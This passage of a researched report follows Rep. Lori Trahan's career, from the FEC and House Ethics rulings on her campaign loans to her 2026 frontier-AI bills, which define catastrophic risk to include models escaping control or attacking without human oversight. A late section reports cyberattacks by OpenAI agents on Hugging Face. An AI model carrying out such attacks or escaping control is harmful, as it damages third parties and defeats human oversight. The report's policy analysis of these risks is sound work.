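The general counsel's reading fits the words of the rule better, since the law counts the candidate's own income but not her spouse's. It is weaker on the joint account, because Massachusetts law let Trahan withdraw everything in it without her husband's permission, and the FEC had sometimes treated an entire joint account as the candidate's. The lawyers answered that a deposit made to fund a campaign is different from ordinary household money. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on the couple's purpose, which the definition of personal funds does not mention.

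The $71,000 loan raised a separate problem. The Ethics Committee and the general counsel's office agreed that Trahan could borrow against her half of the house, which was worth far more than the loan. But her husband repaid the bank on October 11, 2018, nine days after the campaign deposited her check and more than a month before the campaign repaid her. The general counsel's office reasoned that this made him the lender, but the Ethics Committee knew of no rule against what he did.

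### The commissioners' votes

Before the FEC can investigate or seek a settlement, four of its six commissioners must find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. The general counsel's office asked them to make that finding against both Trahans and the campaign, and to go straight to settlement talks because the bank records were already available. On January 10, 2023, the motions failed 2 to 4. The same four commissioners then voted to find no reason to believe that the loans were excessive contributions or that the campaign had misreported the source of the first three. They dismissed two allegations about how the campaign had reported and deposited the $71,000 loan, and closed the case.

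The majority consisted of one Democrat, Dara Lindenbaum, and three Republicans, Sean Cooksey, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor. The dissenters, Shana Broussard and Ellen Weintraub, were both Democrats, so party loyalty does not explain the outcome. The Federal Election Commission's *Certification* (2023) records their votes but not their reasons. The failed motions would have adopted the general counsel's legal analysis, so Broussard and Weintraub presumably agreed with most of it.

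On February 22, Lindenbaum, Cooksey and colleagues explained the majority's reasoning in *Statement of Reasons*, using a simpler argument than the Ethics Committee's. They wrote that a wife "unquestionably" has a right to use money in a couple's joint account, and that the prenuptial agreement only strengthened that conclusion. They rejected the idea that David Trahan had become a lender by paying down a debt he had co-signed. They also objected to the inquiry itself, arguing that the government should hesitate before examining a married couple's finances and that corruption is less of a concern when money passes between spouses.

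Their reasoning has a gap because they quoted the rule on access and control without the words "at the time the individual became a candidate", on which much of the general counsel's case depended, and did not answer the argument from the 1974 negotiators. They admitted that experts had disagreed about the same facts, which they blamed on the complexity of the rules. The vote could reassure another candidate in Trahan's position, but a future commission might read the rule differently.

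The Federal Election Commission (2023) told the Campaign Legal Center in its closing letter that it could ask a court to review the dismissal.

### The reporting errors

Regardless of who owned the money, the campaign had to report it correctly, and the first dispute over its reporting was about dates. The campaign listed the March and June loans on the last day of each quarter, which raised its reported cash on hand by $50,000 each time, although the joint account could not yet cover either check. Donors and reporters use that figure to judge a candidate's strength. The Campaign Legal Center alleged that the campaign had knowingly reported the loans this way to mislead voters.

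Trahan's side replied that FEC rules date a contribution from the day a campaign receives the check and allow ten days to deposit it. The general counsel's office thought this did not apply when the campaign knew the money to cover the check wasn't there, but it advised against pursuing the matter as a deliberate violation. The commissioners found no violation, again by 4 to 2. The Ethics Committee reached a similar result, but wrote that the dates "raise questions" about whether Trahan had meant to increase her cash figures, and cautioned her to be accurate and transparent.

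The campaign made two clearer errors with the $71,000 loan. Its first report, in October 2018, listed the money as an unsecured, interest-free loan from the candidate. The campaign did not disclose until December 15, more than a month after the general election, that the money came from a bank loan at 5.25 percent interest, secured by real estate. It also held the check for 28 days before depositing it, although the limit was ten.

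The campaign admitted the reporting error, called it technical, and said its new law firm had found it. The FEC's decision did not fully clear the campaign. Lindenbaum and colleagues agreed that the original report broke the law and that the deposit was late, but dismissed both matters as not worth further federal resources. They dated the deposit to September 2, two days before Trahan wrote the check, but the bank records give October 2.

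Trahan's separate personal financial disclosures to the House also contained mistakes. She amended them four times between June 2018 and March 2019, adding a stake in a software company, her ownership of Concire, and a note about confidential clients. The most relevant omission was the joint account that all $300,000 had passed through, which she did not list separately until November 16, 2018, ten days after the general election.

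After the election, Trahan revised her campaign and personal filings at least seven times in an effort to make her own money look sufficient for the loans, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Watchdog group calls for investigation of US Rep. Lori Trahan's campaign funds*. Trahan said she regretted "inadvertent omissions and errors". The House Ethics Committee found no evidence that they were deliberate and treated her corrections as a sign of good faith, though it noted that reporters' questions may have prompted some of the corrections. Between 20 and 30 percent of the disclosure statements the committee reviews each year contain errors or need correcting.

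Inexperience is a fair explanation for much of this, but a weaker one for the later loans. On May 7, 2018, an FEC analyst wrote to the campaign, asked where the money for the March loan had come from, and cited the definition of personal funds. A week later, the campaign responded by marking the loan as personal funds. The campaign therefore had the definition in writing before Trahan made the June and August loans, which made up $250,000 of the disputed $300,000.

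## The Energy and Commerce Committee and her work in Congress

Trahan spent her first term, which began in January 2019, on the Armed Services Committee and the Education and Labor Committee. The inquiry into her campaign loans was open for much of that time. Her main bill from those years, the Leonel Rondon Pipeline Safety Act, responded to the gas explosions that had struck the Lawrence area during her recount. Named after the teenager who died, it set stricter safety duties for gas distribution companies. Her congressional office credits her with securing its passage, but Congress put much of it into a wider pipeline safety law, which passed as part of a year-end spending package in December 2020.

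That same month, House Democrats chose her for the Energy and Commerce Committee, and she took her seat in January 2021. The party's Steering and Policy Committee, a panel of leaders and regional representatives, nominates members for each committee. The full Democratic caucus then approves the nominees, and the House confirms them as a formality. Seats on Energy and Commerce are hard to get because the committee oversees so much: drug approval, Medicaid, energy, telephone and internet service, consumer protection and data privacy. The party treats it as an "exclusive" committee, so its members normally give up their other committees. In the same round, the panel picked Kathleen Rice over Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a far better known New Yorker, by 46 votes to 13.

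Trahan probably benefited from a local vacancy. Joe Kennedy III, who had campaigned for her in 2018, was leaving the House and his seat on the committee after losing a Senate primary, and Democrats try to spread these seats across regions. The Ethics Committee's dismissal of her case five months earlier may also have helped.

Trahan has served on the Health Subcommittee and the subcommittee that handles consumer protection in each Congress since 2021. The latter was called Consumer Protection and Commerce in 2021 and 2022; Innovation, Data, and Commerce in 2023 and 2024; and Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade from 2025.

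### Technology bills before 2026

Most of her early technology bills tried to force companies to disclose more. The Social Media DATA Act of 2021 would have required large platforms to keep libraries of the advertisements they ran, including how they were targeted, and give academic researchers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) access. The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022 would have gone much further, creating a new FTC bureau and requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services, act on those risks and submit to independent audits. The DELETE Act, introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have let people submit a single request through the FTC requiring all registered data brokers to delete their personal data.

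None of the three bills reached a House floor vote in the Congress in which Trahan introduced it. Bills by junior members usually don't, and the first two had only Democratic sponsors when she introduced them. But the 2022 platform bill is a clear forerunner of her AI legislation, which also combines a new federal office, risk assessments by the companies and outside auditors to check them.

Trahan's committee seat explains the timing of these bills better than her years at ChoiceStream do, because they all date from after she joined the committee, which writes such laws. Her business background may have made her more comfortable with the subject, and the DATA Act closely fits the company's move into targeted advertising. However, her office's biography mentions both her technology job and her work on protecting children online without connecting them. In her statements on the two AI texts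 of 2026, she gives national security, public safety and jobs as her reasons and does not mention her own experience in the industry.

She has also used the seat to work on health legislation. In November 2026, she and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill to renew federal programs for pandemics and other health emergencies after the programs' core legal authorities lapsed in 2023, according to her office (*Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). She had launched a bipartisan caucus on pandemic preparedness in 2020.

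### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House's research and technology subcommittee, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text published for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Two other Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, and two other Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, joined them. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new AI models, and the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

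Besides safety, the draft covered many subjects, including AI education, research funding and cybersecurity. It would have required employers to say in layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor. On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft. The bill keeps the part on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and leaves out the worker provisions Trahan had praised in June.

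Both texts address "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

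The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, both from Lori Trahan's office, and on the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" developers | Over $500 million in revenue in the past year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years |
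| Independent evaluation | A licensed verifier for every large developer | A yearly compliance audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest |
| Federal overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Power to stop a model | Court injunctions | Court injunctions and emergency orders |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
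| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | No equivalent section |
| State law | Three-year bar on laws aimed at developing AI models | Bar on a narrower group of laws, with no end date |

The change in the first row matters because the July bill would cover a young company that spends billions on training but has little revenue. Such a company would have escaped the June draft's main duties.

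The June text would have a single licensed "independent verification organization" check that a developer followed its own published safety framework and judge whether the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs and would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check that it followed its framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

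Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. It could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the company had failed to fix it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

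The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, which is the largest addition since June. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other safety rules. The center in the June draft would have written voluntary standards and licensed the verifiers.

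The June draft would have overridden any state or local law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to a question-and-answer document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", though Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from being preempted. The draft's own transparency and verification rules would also have expired after three years, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

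The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing their own duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It does not block laws on how people use AI or laws protecting minors, and California's training-data law would probably survive. But the official summary says the preemption clause stops "new" state obligations, then lists three existing state laws as its targets, so courts might have to decide how the clause affects those laws.

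### The objections and her answers

Trahan had drawn criticism over preemption before the June draft appeared. That week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called preemption a "generational mistake" and argued that states had protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control over AI but thought it offered too little protection in return for the authority it took from the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions also opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

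Some conservatives also disliked preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Trahan's office answered that standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblowers "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. She presented the draft as open to change, and responded on the radio the next day to critics who thought it would fail to rein in AI companies (WBUR, *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation*, 2026). In July she defended the FRONTIER Act as giving developers "a single, clear national standard".

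There is a good case for one standard, since the same few companies release the same models in every state. But Trahan's own record lends some support to Carson, because Congress never voted on her DELETE Act, while California passed a similar law with the same name in 2023.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* acknowledged that the July bill met several of the June complaints, but objected that preemption would start at once and never expire, even though the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports the concern about timing. Developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. The largest would have up to another year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take a client, and the licensing rules alone could take 180 days. If the bill preempted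 state laws on the day of enactment, neither the old rules nor most of the new ones would apply for a time. Delaying preemption until the federal duties began would close this gap while keeping the national standard.

ARI also complained that companies would decide whether a dangerous model was worth releasing. The bill does define protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A licensed verifier would review that judgment for the largest developers, and the Secretary could intervene if the danger was imminent, but otherwise the company would decide whether to release the model.

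The group's third complaint, that whistleblowers would have no avenue to report a violation, is a little overstated. The bill would create a confidential channel for any member of the public, presumably including an employee, to report a critical safety incident. But the Under Secretary would not have to read these reports. An employee who sent one would also not have the protections in the June draft, which included reinstatement and double back pay for anyone punished for reporting a violation.

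It is also unclear whether the new office could do its job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. That could be a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for its center from 2027 to 2029, but the summary of the July bill lists no such sum.

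Supporters see the small office as an advantage. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues that the bill draws on the expertise of private specialists and leaves the Commerce Department to set licensing criteria and step in only when danger is imminent. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but said it was a first step that could pass.

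Trahan favors regulating superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, while its development continues. She does not support the moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed in a rival bill. The closest thing to a pause in her bill is the emergency orders, which would apply to one developer's model at a time.

### Where the bill stands

The June draft remained a draft, but the FRONTIER Act was introduced as H.R. 9925. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September.

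On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter from ten members, three of them Republicans, urgently asking House leaders to take up AI legislation. The letter followed cyberattacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). It mentioned bills that committees had approved and others they had yet to consider. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

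Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act would then go before a House under Democratic control, with Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. That might give Trahan more say over the text. It would also give more weight to the Democrats who object to preemption, since their party would decide which bills come to a vote.

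### Elections, party leadership and the next Congress

Trahan has had little trouble keeping her seat. No Republican ran against her in 2020 or 2024. In 2022 she beat Dean Tran, a former state senator, by 154,496 votes to 88,585, or 63.5 percent to 36.4. She was unopposed in the September 2026 primary and faced Gary Grossi, a Republican, and Kevin Ades, an independent, in November. She was the heavy favorite in a Democratic-leaning district, in an election in which her party won the House.

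Trahan joined the party's leadership on November 29, 2023, as a co-chair of the Democratic Policy and Communications Committee. She replaced Dean Phillips of Minnesota, who had stepped down shortly before he challenged President Biden for the presidential nomination. She is also a senior whip, who counts and gathers votes for the party, and she sits on the Steering and Policy Committee, the panel that chose her for Energy and Commerce.

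Her time as co-chair is about to end. *Sarah McBride Becomes The First Trans Member Of Congressional Leadership* (Reed, 2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, House Democrats elected Sarah McBride, Maxwell Frost and Sydney Kamlager-Dove to the three co-chair posts for the next Congress. Four people ran, but Reed does not name the fourth, so it is unclear whether Trahan sought another term. Co-chairs have often moved up to higher posts. Hakeem Jeffries was a co-chair before he became the party's leader, and Lauren Underwood, who served alongside Trahan, was just elected caucus vice chair.

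GBH's *Jeffries, Clark to make history as next House leaders* (2026) reported that Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker on November 18 by 251 votes to 11, and that Katherine Clark, from the neighboring Fifth District, will be majority leader. Trahan's committee work for 2027 is less certain. Members of Energy and Commerce usually keep their seats from one Congress to the next, but the committee's Democrats choose subcommittee chairs largely by seniority, and several of them have served longer than she has.
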